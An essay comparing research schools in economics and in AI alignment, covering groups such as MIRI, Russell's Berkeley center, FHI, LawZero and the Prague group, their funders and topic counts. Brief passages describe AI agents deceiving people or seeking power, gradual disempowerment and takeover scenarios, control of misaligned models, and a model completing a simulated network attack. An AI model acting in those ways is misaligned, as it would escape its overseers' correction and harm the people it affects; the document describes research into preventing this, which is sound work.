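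They also tested for camps directly, by measuring how closely answers matched within each of the 820 pairs of panelists. Neither pairs from the same department nor pairs with doctorates from the same university agreed significantly more than other pairs. Gordon and Dahl then picked out questions on which one answer fit "Chicago price theory" and the other fit concerns about inequality or market failure. If there were a Chicago camp, some panelists should have repeatedly given the Chicago answer while others avoided it, but the differences between panelists were no larger than chance would produce.

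The panel was poorly suited to detecting the division that Önder and Terviö found, which may explain why its results seem to disagree with the citation study. Its seven departments were Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford, Yale and Berkeley. In the citation data for the top 20 universities, all of these except Chicago are in the saltwater group, and Chicago is nearly neutral. Minnesota and Rochester, the most freshwater of the top 20, were not represented. Gordon and Dahl considered Stanford traditionally conservative too, so by their classification the panel was less lopsided.

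The panel was also small. Gordon and Dahl estimated that being in the same department raised the correlation between two panelists' answers by 0.008, compared with an average correlation of 0.083, but the margin of error on that estimate runs from about −0.03 to 0.04. Colleagues' answers could have been about 50% more strongly correlated than other panelists', and Gordon and Dahl might not have detected it.

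The economist Klein, in *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, complained that Gordon and Dahl presented agreement among 41 selected panelists as agreement among economists in general, and that many of the questions put to the panel were uncontroversial. In 2010 he and two colleagues had surveyed 299 economics professors about 17 reforms that would each restrict individual liberty or expand government activity. He saw a consensus on only about four, concerning trade, prostitution, immigration and abortion. Professors who voted Democratic often gave quite different answers from those who voted Republican.

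However, Klein asked whether people supported a reform, which depends on their values as well as their economic beliefs. Two economists might agree that raising the minimum wage would increase some people's pay and put others out of work, but still disagree about whether to raise it.

Other researchers have challenged the result using the panel's own answers. *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023) reports that van Gunten and colleagues applied a different statistical model to the same data and found a consistent ideological dimension beneath the general agreement. Panelists' positions on this dimension were related to their political party, department and informal social networks. Jelveh and colleagues estimated economists' politics from the wording of their academic articles and found that the estimates correlated with the economists' answers on the panel. So the panel is good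 evidence that leading economists agree about many things, but the finding that their departments make no difference depends on the method of analysis.

Javdani and Chang tested whether economists judge ideas on their merits. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how much they agreed with 15 statements by prominent economists. Everyone saw the same statements, but the researchers randomly attributed each one to a mainstream economist, a less mainstream economist or no one. Replacing the mainstream name with the less mainstream one reduced agreement by 7.3% on average, and removing the name reduced it by 11.3%. In the same survey, 82% of the economists said people should judge a statement only by its content.

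Javdani and Chang concluded that both ideology and authority bias economists. The evidence for authority is stronger. If economists rejected statements because they disliked the author's ideology, a less mainstream name should have reduced agreement more than no name, but on average it reduced agreement less. The experiment compared mainstream economists with others, and both freshwater and saltwater economists can be mainstream, so it provides little evidence about the freshwater-saltwater division. But it does make the panel's consensus less reassuring, because some economists may agree because they trust the same famous people rather than because they have studied the evidence themselves.

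Disagreeing can also end friendships. Javdani and Chang quote David Card, whose research suggested that raising the minimum wage had only a minor effect on employment. He said he lost many friends over this, including people from his first job, at Chicago, who thought he was betraying "the cause of economics as a whole". His friends evidently thought of their view as simply economics, rather than the approach of one school.

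### Following two theories across the map

A third kind of evidence comes from tracing particular ideas. The efficient market hypothesis, which says that prices fully reflect the available information, is one of the ideas most closely associated with Chicago. Its best-known rival, behavioral finance, explains strange price movements by the psychology of investors. If the two schools were regional, universities near the Great Lakes should have favored the first theory and those on the coasts the second.

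Wójcik, Kreston and McGill (2012), in *Freshwater, Saltwater, and Deepwater*, checked this by counting who cited three founding papers of efficient market theory and three of behavioral finance up to 2010. Coastal economists cited the efficient market papers heavily from the beginning. Freshwater universities accounted for a larger share of the citations to the behavioral papers (17.5%) than to the efficient market papers (14.5%). Richard Thaler, a founder of behavioral finance, had an office at Chicago around the corner from Eugene Fama, who wrote all three of the efficient market papers.

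Papers can be cited in order to criticize them, and Wójcik and colleagues could not tell hostile citations from friendly ones. But they also found that freshwater and saltwater economists had written papers together about both theories from early on, which would be odd if the two groups had been hostile to each other. They suggested that people could stop using the term "Chicago School", at least for these theories.

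Wójcik and colleagues' result fits the citation study better than it first appears to, because Önder and Terviö found the smallest gap in finance. The two studies also define the camps differently. Wójcik and colleagues classified universities by their distance from the Great Lakes and the oceans, while Önder and Terviö classified them by whom they cite. New York University, UCLA and Pennsylvania are saltwater under the first definition and freshwater under the second. If a school of thought had members both in Chicago and on the coasts, regional totals would not show it.

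### Why economists can cite differently but agree

Researchers who build on different work, and therefore cite different people, can still reach the same conclusions. Suppose two economists want to know whether a steel tariff would make cars more expensive. One uses a mathematical model of the whole economy that she learned in Minnesota, and cites the people who developed it. The other compares car prices before and after earlier tariffs, and cites the people at Harvard who taught him how. Their approaches differ, and a citation study would put them in different groups. But if both conclude that the tariff would raise prices, a survey of their opinions would find that they agree.

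Economists with different approaches may argue for years over a question and eventually reach the same answer. Their approaches would then affect new questions more than old ones. Gordon and Dahl's results fit this explanation. The share of answers that contradicted the consensus was about 8 percentage points lower on questions with a large academic literature than on questions that nobody had studied, and the share that were uncertain was 25 points lower. But even on questions with little research behind them, Gordon and Dahl found no sign that answers differed by department.

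The gap in citations is also fairly small. For every 100 citations to universities in the other group, there are about 116 to universities in the same group. People who read that much of each other's work have plenty of opportunities to change their minds.

### Moving laboratories to test the effect of place

Even a clear difference between universities wouldn't show that the universities caused it, since they may have hired people who already thought alike. The Nobel laureate Robert Solow thought the location of his office had changed his career. He had expected to work on statistics, but regular conversations with Paul Samuelson drew him toward other parts of economics. He might have moved toward them anyway, though. A proper test needs researchers who got new neighbors for reasons unrelated to their work.

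Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied the Jussieu science campus in Paris, where the French government's ban on asbestos led to five waves of laboratory moves between 1997 and 2014. A separate body managed the asbestos removal, and laboratories often had to move at short notice with little say over where they went. The moves brought 383 pairs of labs from different buildings into the same one and separated 248 pairs that had shared a building.

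The moves show that simply comparing nearby labs with distant ones can exaggerate the effect of proximity. Before the moves, labs in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as labs in different buildings. During the moves, when labs were placed largely to suit the builders, the difference fell to 14% and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the original difference probably arose because labs that wanted to work together had arranged to be close.

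However, proximity did have an effect of its own. Catalini compared each pair of labs before and after a move, using pairs whose distance hadn't changed to account for general trends. Becoming neighbors made two labs 3.5 times as likely to collaborate, though only 0.4% of all pairs collaborated in a given year. Collaboration didn't increase before the moves, though it would have if labs had secretly picked their new neighbors, and it took at least two years to increase afterward. The effect came mainly from labs that had previously worked on different topics and cited different literature.

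Catalini thinks proximity helps mostly by introducing people. He found no significant fall in collaboration between labs that moved apart, presumably because they already knew each other. He also mentions an experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned scientists from one university to spend 90 minutes in a room together. Pairs who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. But unfamiliar neighbors didn't always lead to more collaboration. During the moves, the labs at Jussieu did a smaller share of their work with other labs on campus and a larger share by themselves.

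The campus also provides evidence about approaches, because Catalini measured how similar two labs' reference lists were, leaving out any papers they had written together. The lists started to grow more alike a couple of years after labs became neighbors, and grew less alike after labs moved apart. So being in the same building can change what scientists read even when they didn't choose the building.

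But if sharing a building had given the labs a lasting common approach, that approach should have survived their separation better than it did. Reading the same papers is also only part of sharing an approach. And "place" here operates at a very small scale, since the labs were on average 170 meters apart and it still mattered which ones shared a building. A whole university may be too large to act as one place, which would help explain how Chicago could house both its famous school and the Cowles Commission.

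### When a leading scientist dies

Skeptics suggest instead that schools depend more on their founders than on their locations. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a similar idea by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The timing of a death is usually unrelated to the state of a field, so any sudden change in the field afterward is probably due to the loss of the scientist.

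To see what changed, Azoulay and colleagues divided biology and medicine into very small subfields. For each recent paper from a star's laboratory, they used a National Library of Medicine search tool to find other papers on the same subject. The tool compares keywords and wording and ignores who cited or worked with whom. For example, in 1998 the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, published a paper on how budding yeast forms spores. The tool found 72 related articles, which made up one subfield. They matched this subfield with others whose stars were still alive, including one based on a hepatitis C paper from the same journal and year. In all, they compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not.

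After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published less in the subfield, but other scientists published more. Azoulay and colleagues put this increase at 8.6% on average in an earlier version of the study. Most of it came from scientists in other fields rather than the star's local rivals. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were especially likely to become highly cited.

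Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The stars apparently hadn't kept them out by controlling money or journals, since fewer than 1% of the stars sat on the panels that review grant proposals for the US National Institutes of Health. Even after a star died, fewer outsiders entered subfields in which the star's collaborators formed a close group or could influence who received grants or got published.

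These results support the view that founders matter, and they suggest that a dominant scientist can hold back other approaches without trying to. But they show who enters a subject after its leader is gone, not whether the leader's own approach survives. Collaborators might publish less because they have given up the approach, or because they have lost a coauthor who brought in ideas and grants. The study also doesn't test the effect of location, since a subfield's members could work anywhere. And Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields structured differently from the life sciences, where most researchers belong to small, nearly independent groups.

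A research school passes on its approach, so the best evidence would be how its members work after they leave. Neither the Paris study nor the study of deaths followed individual scientists from one institution to another. Economists already have records that could be used for this. Önder and Terviö reconstructed where authors had worked between 1977 and 2010 in order to assign citations to universities, and identified more than 36,000 authors whose articles were cited. Such records could show whether economists who move from Rochester to Berkeley change what they cite. If they soon cite the same work as their new colleagues, their surroundings probably matter more than their training. People usually choose when and where to move, though, so the most informative cases would be economists who had to leave because their department closed.

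## Whether alignment groups in different places work differently

Alignment research is a small enough field to compare its groups directly on their assumptions about advanced AI, methods, standards of evidence, founders and funders. Groups in different cities differ, sometimes sharply. However, some of the sharpest differences are between groups near each other, and groups on different continents share donors, trainees and former colleagues.

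The table describes each group's most distinctive work. Large organizations such as Google DeepMind also employ people who would answer differently.

| Group | Assumption about advanced AI | Main method | Evidence it relies on | Founders and their background | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Berkeley | Superintelligence from anything like today's methods would kill everyone | Policy research and public argument (mathematics until about 2022) | Arguments about how such a system would behave | Eliezer Yudkowsky, self-taught | Individual donors |
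| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | A machine is dangerous if it is certain about its goal | Mathematical models of people and machines, with experiments | Proofs and peer-reviewed experiments | Stuart Russell, computer science | Philanthropists and research grants |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford, 2005–2024 | New technologies could decide humanity's long-term future | Philosophical analysis and rough quantitative models | Arguments and estimates | Nick Bostrom, philosophy and physics | James Martin, later mainly Open Philanthropy |
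| Google DeepMind's safety teams, London | Human-level AI may come from current methods | Experiments on the company's own models | Measured results | Machine learning researchers | Google |
| UK AI Security Institute, London | Dangerous abilities may appear soon, so governments must be able to measure them | Tests of frontier models | Performance in controlled tests | British government, with staff from labs and universities | Taxpayers |
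| LawZero, Montreal | AI that pursues goals of its own is the main danger | Design of an AI that predicts but doesn't act | Mathematical arguments and prototypes | Yoshua Bengio, deep learning | Philanthropists |
| Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), Prague | Problems between AIs, people and institutions affect one another | Theory from several sciences, with experiments | Formal models and observed behavior | Jan Kulveit, physics | Donors, with a university as host |
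| Timaeus, Melbourne and elsewhere | How a model learns determines what it will do later | A mathematical theory of learning | Theorems, and predictions checked on models | Mathematicians and physicists | Philanthropists |
| University and state laboratories, Beijing and Shanghai | Safety should keep pace with capability | Training methods and tests | Mostly test scores | Machine learning academics | Mostly the state |

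### Opposite approaches in Berkeley

MIRI and Russell's center have been neighbors since the center opened in 2016. According to MIRI (2025), if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. MIRI spent its first two decades on technical research meant to make superintelligence safe. It now wants governments to stop companies from building it, and does only a little technical work. In 2025, MIRI's communications team of about seven people promoted a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its governance team drafted an international agreement.

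*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the research agenda of MIRI's governance team, favors building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI work worldwide. Countries would then use it to halt frontier development. In September 2026 the team published an explanation of how inspectors could verify what computing power is used for. In October MIRI updated a memo that collects the Chinese government's statements about cooperating on AI.

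Russell's center tries instead to design machines that people can control. Its best-known idea is that a machine should be unsure what people want and should learn it from their behavior. Suppose a household robot estimates that throwing out old papers has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Throwing them out is worth −2 points on average, and leaving them alone is worth 0. But if the robot starts throwing them out and lets the owner stop it, the owner will allow only the good outcome, so this option is worth 6 points on average. The robot therefore has a reason to let its owner switch it off. It would have no such reason if it were certain the papers were rubbish, and less of one if the owner often made mistakes.

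People at both organizations think that a machine with the wrong goal could be catastrophic, but they disagree about what to do. MIRI describes modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted", meaning that developers train them without choosing what forms inside. If that's right, nobody knows how to give a powerful system the uncertainty that Russell's design needs.

Location can't explain this disagreement, since the two groups share a city. Their employers probably explain part of it. Doctoral students need results they can publish, while MIRI can fund a book that, by its own account, cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. The founders' backgrounds also matter. Russell is a computer scientist who wrote a standard AI textbook, and Yudkowsky never went to university.

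MIRI's history suggests that different parts of a group's approach can have different causes. MIRI has believed for more than twenty years that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The influence of its founder, Yudkowsky, seems to explain that belief better than it explains MIRI's method. MIRI stayed in Berkeley and kept Yudkowsky and Soares, but it switched from mathematics to politics when its leaders lost hope that technical research would succeed in time.

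### How Oxford gained and lost its institute

FHI owed its existence more to a donor than to Oxford's philosophers. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom and a few colleagues to study humanity's future for three years. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that one of Bostrom's first hires was Anders Sandberg, a fellow Swede who belonged to the same online community of transhumanists, people who want to radically improve human biology. The two men therefore shared an outlook before they worked together at FHI.

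The office still mattered. The institute had a central room surrounded by whiteboards, and Bostrom excused his staff from teaching so they could think and argue. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that he often failed to reach his desk in the morning because colleagues drew him into research conversations on the way. This resembles the Paris laboratories, where sharing a building mattered more than sharing a campus.

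Money determined many of the early topics. At first the institute had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to bring in money. The European Union funded a project on the ethics of improving human thinking. The reinsurance company Amlin provided £0.9 million for research on whether insurers were in danger because they all relied on the same imperfect models of catastrophes. Although this project studied correlated failure, Sandberg says it was not a natural fit, and the institute later handed it over to others. Between 2005 and 2016, about 60% of the institute's funding came through Martin's school at Oxford.

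AI became one of the institute's main subjects almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about many kinds of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), and the chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. After the book's success, Open Philanthropy became the institute's most important funder and granted it £13.3 million in 2018. The institute grew to about 40 people, who could form their own teams and choose their own questions.

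The growth made the institute's relationship with Oxford's philosophy faculty harder. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was frequently cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". The faculty formally housed the institute, but the two groups disagreed about what counted as good research. Chicago had a similar split between its economics department and the Cowles Commission.

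Unlike at Chicago, one of these two groups had power over the other. The faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, so much of the 2018 grant went unspent. Kulveit, who worked there at the time, wanted to expand a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a donor offered to pay. But the university could not easily accept the donor's money, partly because it would have paid for outside programmers, so the expansion never happened. The institute's largest team left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024.

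People disagree about who was to blame. Every former staff member Ough spoke to thought the faculty had intended the restrictions to throttle the institute. Staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had also worked there, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its program for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and faulted Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Oxford has said little, so most of the public evidence comes from the institute's side. In a statement that a commenter quotes in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, the university called the closure a "difficult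 decision" and praised the institute's contribution.

The closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute says AI labs, government agencies and other research centers now pursue its topics. But its former members took very different approaches. Jan Leike went on to help develop training on human feedback, and later worked on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic. Owain Evans helped create a widely used test of whether models tell the truth. Kulveit founded the group in Prague, which works mainly on theory. The institute apparently passed on a sense of which problems matter, as Servos thought research schools do, but not a common method. These researchers also began to leave before the institute closed, so the closure can't be the only reason they work differently.

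### Employers in London and a founder in Montreal

At Google DeepMind, safety researchers can examine and retrain some of the world's most capable models, so they use methods that require this access. The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several companies. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it later that month. A minister or a company deciding whether a model is safe to release can use results like these more easily than a theorem about ideal agents.

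Neither approach depends on London. METR, which also tests frontier models, is in Berkeley, and so are many of the people who developed DeepMind's ideas. Rohin Shah, who took his doctorate at Russell's center, and Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, went on to lead safety work at DeepMind. Employers therefore shape how researchers work more than cities do, mainly by giving them access to models and a reason to produce quick, practical answers. But people with the same employer can still disagree about evidence. The UK institute's staff included people who study scheming, as well as Summerfield and his colleagues, who criticized such research.

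In Montreal, the founder explains LawZero's approach better than the location does. Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, launched LawZero in June 2025 because he feared that companies were building AI agents they might not be able to control. His proposed "Scientist AI" would weigh different explanations of what it observes and estimate how likely each is to be true, without pursuing goals in the world as an agent does. People could use it to supervise other systems. If a company's AI agent tried to change a hospital's software, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a simple rule could block the change if the chance were too high.

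Bengio had spent decades building up AI research in Montreal, so the city offered him colleagues and recruits. But an important part of his idea resembles Russell's, since both want machines to stay uncertain rather than settle on one answer too early. They disagree about whether the machine should act on people's behalf. Bengio was also famous before he took up this work, so he could have raised money for it in any large city.

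### Imported disciplines in Prague and Melbourne

The Prague group is one of the clearest examples of starting from a different assumption. Most alignment research concentrates on the relationship between one AI system and its developers, and leaves political and institutional problems to others. Kulveit and his colleagues think these problems all strongly affect one another. For instance, an AI might obey its developer perfectly and persuade people so well that it changes who wins elections.

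This led the group to study what it calls hierarchical agency. Game theory describes how separate agents, such as two companies in the same market, bargain or fight. A company behaves somewhat like a single agent, but it consists of employees with goals of their own. The company can change those goals, and the employees can change what the company does. The group wants mathematics that describes influence in both directions as precisely as game theory describes rivals. It hopes to use this to study how AI systems might affect governments, or how a person with conflicting wishes could direct an AI.

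*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), whose lead author was Kulveit, makes the related argument that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI suddenly became much more capable or tried to seize power. In this scenario, AI would replace people in the economy, government and culture until these systems no longer depended on people and stopped serving them. If this is the main danger, research that only prevents a sudden takeover won't be enough.

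Yudkowsky objected to the group's approach when it introduced itself in 2022. He thought getting a single AI to do what its developers want was far harder and deadlier than all the other problems, and that people were choosing the easier ones because nobody knew how to solve it. Kulveit later wrote in *Hierarchical Agency* that the distance between his group's work and the "median of current AI safety discourse" had become too large. He had repeatedly failed to finish an introduction to the theory, so he published a conversation in which he explained it to Anthropic's Claude.

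The founder's training explains much of this. Kulveit has a doctorate in physics from Charles University in Prague and a background in complex networks, according to MATS's *Jan Kulveit*. His group belongs to the university's Center for Theoretical Study, where it can talk to physicists, biologists and anthropologists. On the center's website, the group says it draws on ecology and information theory as well as machine learning. But it chose this setting partly for easier access to scientists in other fields, so its location is partly a result of its approach.

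Some of the Prague group's ideas also came from elsewhere, and versions of its approach existed in several cities. Its work on "ecosystems" of many AI systems builds on a proposal that Eric Drexler wrote at FHI in Oxford. The group saw the work of David Krueger, now in Montreal, and Andrew Critch, in Berkeley, as closely related to its own, and Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Some of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* had already raised the idea of gradual disempowerment in 2023 and early 2024.

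Timaeus's parent discipline also explains its approach better than its location does. The approach comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed in Tokyo. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician in Melbourne who previously worked in algebraic geometry, helped bring the theory to alignment. Two models can score equally well on their training data but work differently inside. The theory helps researchers measure how far a model's internal settings could change without making it perform worse. They can track this measure during training to look for moments when the model develops a new way of solving a problem.

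In 2025 Timaeus began to study how small changes in the training data affect different parts of a language model. Its staff have worked in Berkeley, London and Melbourne. An algebraic geometer in any of these cities would find the theory behind the group's work easier to learn than most machine learning engineers would, and mathematical background is a better clue than location to who joins.

### Language, law and the state in China

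Technical work in Beijing and Shanghai looks fairly similar to Western work. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing organization Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks. The laboratory also tests models for abilities that could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, as the labs and the UK institute do. At Peking University, Yaodong Yang's group developed a version of training on human feedback that scores helpfulness and harm separately, so developers can limit harm instead of trading it against helpfulness in a single score. Yang took his doctorate in London, and the basic method of training on human feedback came from OpenAI and DeepMind.

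Researchers in Beijing don't all take the same approach either. Yi Zeng, whose background is in brain-inspired AI, argues that people and very capable AI systems should adapt to each other and eventually live together as partners. Yang's group mostly works on training models to follow human preferences. Zeng's discipline probably explains this difference better than anything specific to Beijing.

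The Chinese state has a clearer influence on what counts as safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China's rules for chatbots cover political content as well as physical dangers. A Chinese laboratory may therefore describe work on censorship and biological weapons as part of the same field. The law is the more likely cause, since companies would have to follow the rules even if Chinese had separate words for safety and security. Language also affects what outsiders see, because Chinese academics often publish in English to reach the big machine learning conferences. Foreign readers who know only these papers will miss what the same people write for officials at home, and may conclude that Chinese research is more like their own than it is.

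### The people and money that connect the groups

Many young researchers train in short fellowships, which could spread one approach between cities. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay compiled the largest dataset on their movements, using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine programs. They included 218 from MATS, 118 from GovAI's fellowship and 84 from ERA, a program in Cambridge. Of the 647, 139 (21.5%) had attended at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done so before the program Clay was studying and 72 afterward, so 13 had done both.

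The strongest connections were mostly between programs on similar subjects. Clay found 13 moves between MATS, which is based mainly in Berkeley, and SPAR, which is remote, and another 13 between GovAI and ERA, which both train people in AI governance. There were six moves between MATS and ERA, even though they are on different continents.

Nearly four-fifths of the alumni listed no other fellowship, so these numbers do not show a closed group moving from program to program. Clay thought the programs mostly recruited people from outside the usual route. But he could count only people who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn, and people are less likely to list less competitive fellowships, so the real overlap is probably larger. The data also do not record what approach anyone learned. Someone who attends two programs might learn the same assumptions in both, or hear the second group criticize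 the first.

Clay's estimates of where people went afterward are rougher. He thought about 80% still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits, but he had no formal definition and made these judgments quickly. People who have left the field may also be less likely to mention a fellowship, which would make the figure too high. He estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. This leaves out people on the safety teams, whose number would matter more for judging whether labs draw researchers away from other approaches.

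Some training is now mostly remote. The *MIRI Technical Governance Research Fellowship* in early 2026 lasted eight weeks, with the first week in Berkeley and the rest remote by default. Chicago's economics students spent months in their workshops. If MIRI's fellows pick up its approach as thoroughly as those students picked up Chicago's, being in the same place matters less than Chicago's history suggests. MIRI could test this by comparing what its remote fellows and its Berkeley staff work on a few years later.

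Mentors, conferences and online forums also connect these places. Kulveit has mentored MATS fellows, who can learn his ideas without moving to Prague. Demis Hassabis presented at an FHI conference in 2011, shortly after he co-founded DeepMind. FHI also helped start the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, which led to LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers later published. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) listed people from LawZero and MATS, and from the Chinese companies ByteDance and RealAI. This contact helps groups learn what others are doing, but it doesn't show that they agree.

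Researchers in different places share some assumptions. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Ajeya Cotra and Evan Hubinger, who worked in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Krueger, who was then in Cambridge, all stressed the moment when AI systems become able to do AI research, because they thought progress might become much faster after that. They may have learned this from the same sources or worked it out separately, and three answers can't show which. The interviews also did not compare cities systematically.

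Shared donors also connect these groups. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a panel of evaluators where his money would do most good. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, $706,000 for the Prague group and $276,000 for Timaeus, although most of this depended on the groups raising matching donations. Tallinn also helped fund LawZero. These groups disagree about what the main danger is and how to study it, so sharing a donor evidently has not made them think alike.

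The choice of evaluators seems to have mattered. Three people on a panel concerned with freedom recommended $689,000 of the Prague group's money, while the six on the main panel recommended only $17,000. An unusual group can therefore depend heavily on a few people who like its work. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were both on the main panel, but that panel accounted for only $46,000 of MIRI's recommendation, so the votes of MIRI's leaders don't explain its large grant.

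MIRI had been unsure whether its donors would support its turn to politics. By June 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it had received $1.8 million from about 350 donors, $1.6 million in matching money from Tallinn's fund and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is also Coefficient Giving's main source of money, gave another $10 million, about 61% of the total. MIRI holds some of the field's most unusual views about what to do, and it now depends heavily on the same fortune as many of the groups that disagree with it.

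## How concentrated alignment research is in topics, authors, funders and tools

Several people have recently counted papers, training projects, coauthors and grants, mostly for the wider field of AI safety. They found a fair spread of topics and a great many authors, but one donor gives most of the philanthropic money. Such counts show how much of the field a single decision or mistake could affect. Counting funders can't show how far researchers agree, though, because one fortune funds groups that disagree about almost everything. Tools are a newer concern, since many researchers study the same AI models and some now use those models to do the research.

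### Topics at the big conferences

The largest count of papers by topic covers those that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts, and sorted those into 17 topics. Safety's share of all papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

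| Topic | What researchers try to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explain a model's behavior from its internal workings | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people want | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Keep models working when someone feeds them misleading input | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
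| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise AI whose work people can't easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Eleven smaller topics | Includes scheming (34 papers), agent foundations (27) and AI control (9) | 267 | 11.5% |

These figures partly reflect which papers the conferences tend to accept. AI control, for example, is research on stopping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Redwood Research, the organization best known for it, received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2023, yet the conferences accepted only nine papers on the subject. The count leaves out preprints, workshop papers, reports and forum posts, where much work on control and agent foundations appears. A different classifier might also count different papers, because the boundary between safety and neighboring subjects, such as fairness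 or chatbots that make things up, is unclear.

The effective number measures how concentrated such a list is with a single number. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is the inverse of the Herfindahl index that Evans and Larivière used for citations. If four topics each have 25% of the papers, the effective number is 4. If one topic has 70% and three have 10% each, it is 1/(0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.9, so the field is roughly as concentrated as one with two equal topics. For the 17 conference topics, it is about 6.1. The people who compiled this count and the funding data below did not calculate effective numbers, so all those given here are new calculations from their data.

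The result depends heavily on how finely the topics are divided. On the website for Arb Research's catalogue, the page *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 14 agendas within interpretability alone. They include 44 papers on breaking a model's activity into simple features, 12 on tracing a behavior back to the training data and 11 on detecting lies. The effective number of agendas on that page is 8.9. If the interpretability papers among the 657 conference papers were divided in the same proportions, the effective number of topics for the whole field would rise from 6.1 to about 10.7. Merging adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards, which all deal largely with people who try to fool or misuse a model, would instead lower it to about 4.2. The figure of 6.1 would be more informative when compared with one for another year or field under the same classification.

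In the conference data, most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the established community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a safety organization or funder on the compilers' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the compilers could retrieve did, or about 16%. The number of papers with such a connection grew thirtyfold, while the number without one grew about two hundredfold. The compilers think they missed around a tenth of the connections, which would hardly affect the trend.

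This is evidence against a closed circle, at least at conferences. But the newcomers may be working on problems that insiders chose. And much of the work a classifier labels as safety, such as making chatbots refuse harmful requests, interests companies and academics who have never worried about a catastrophe. Their papers add to the field but may not test the assumptions that concern the critics.

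### Projects for newcomers

Conference papers show what researchers were doing months or years earlier. For a sign of what comes next, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) analyzes the projects that senior researchers offer to trainees, using the public lists of four programs: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg, who had been applying for such positions, labeled every project or mentor's stream with its research themes and described the projects as "more like a bet than a menu".

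This design suits the question of monoculture because the projects show which approaches newcomers will have a chance to learn. But it counts only the projects offered, so if half of them concern interpretability and hardly anyone applies for those, the next generation of researchers will work on a different mix of topics than the list suggests. Looking at these four programs also leaves out some important routes into the field, including Anthropic's own fellowship.

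Themes are hard to count when one project has several. SPAR listed 137 projects in spring 2026. In one, fellows would work with Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of Berkeley on a "neural circuit breaker", which would look for internal signs that an AI agent was about to deceive people or seek power, and then stop it. SPAR tagged this project as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. If a hundred projects were close copies of it with the same three tags, a count of tags would show three equally popular topics, with an effective number of 3, even though every trainee was learning the same thing.

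### Authors and the divide between safety and ethics

The most detailed data on authors come from Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They studied how often people who work on AI safety collaborate with people who work on AI ethics, which covers subjects such as fairness, accountability and the harm current systems do. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then filtered them with keywords and a language model, in that order, which left 6,442 relevant papers by 20,690 authors. Their collaboration network includes only the 4,564 authors who wrote at least two of these papers.

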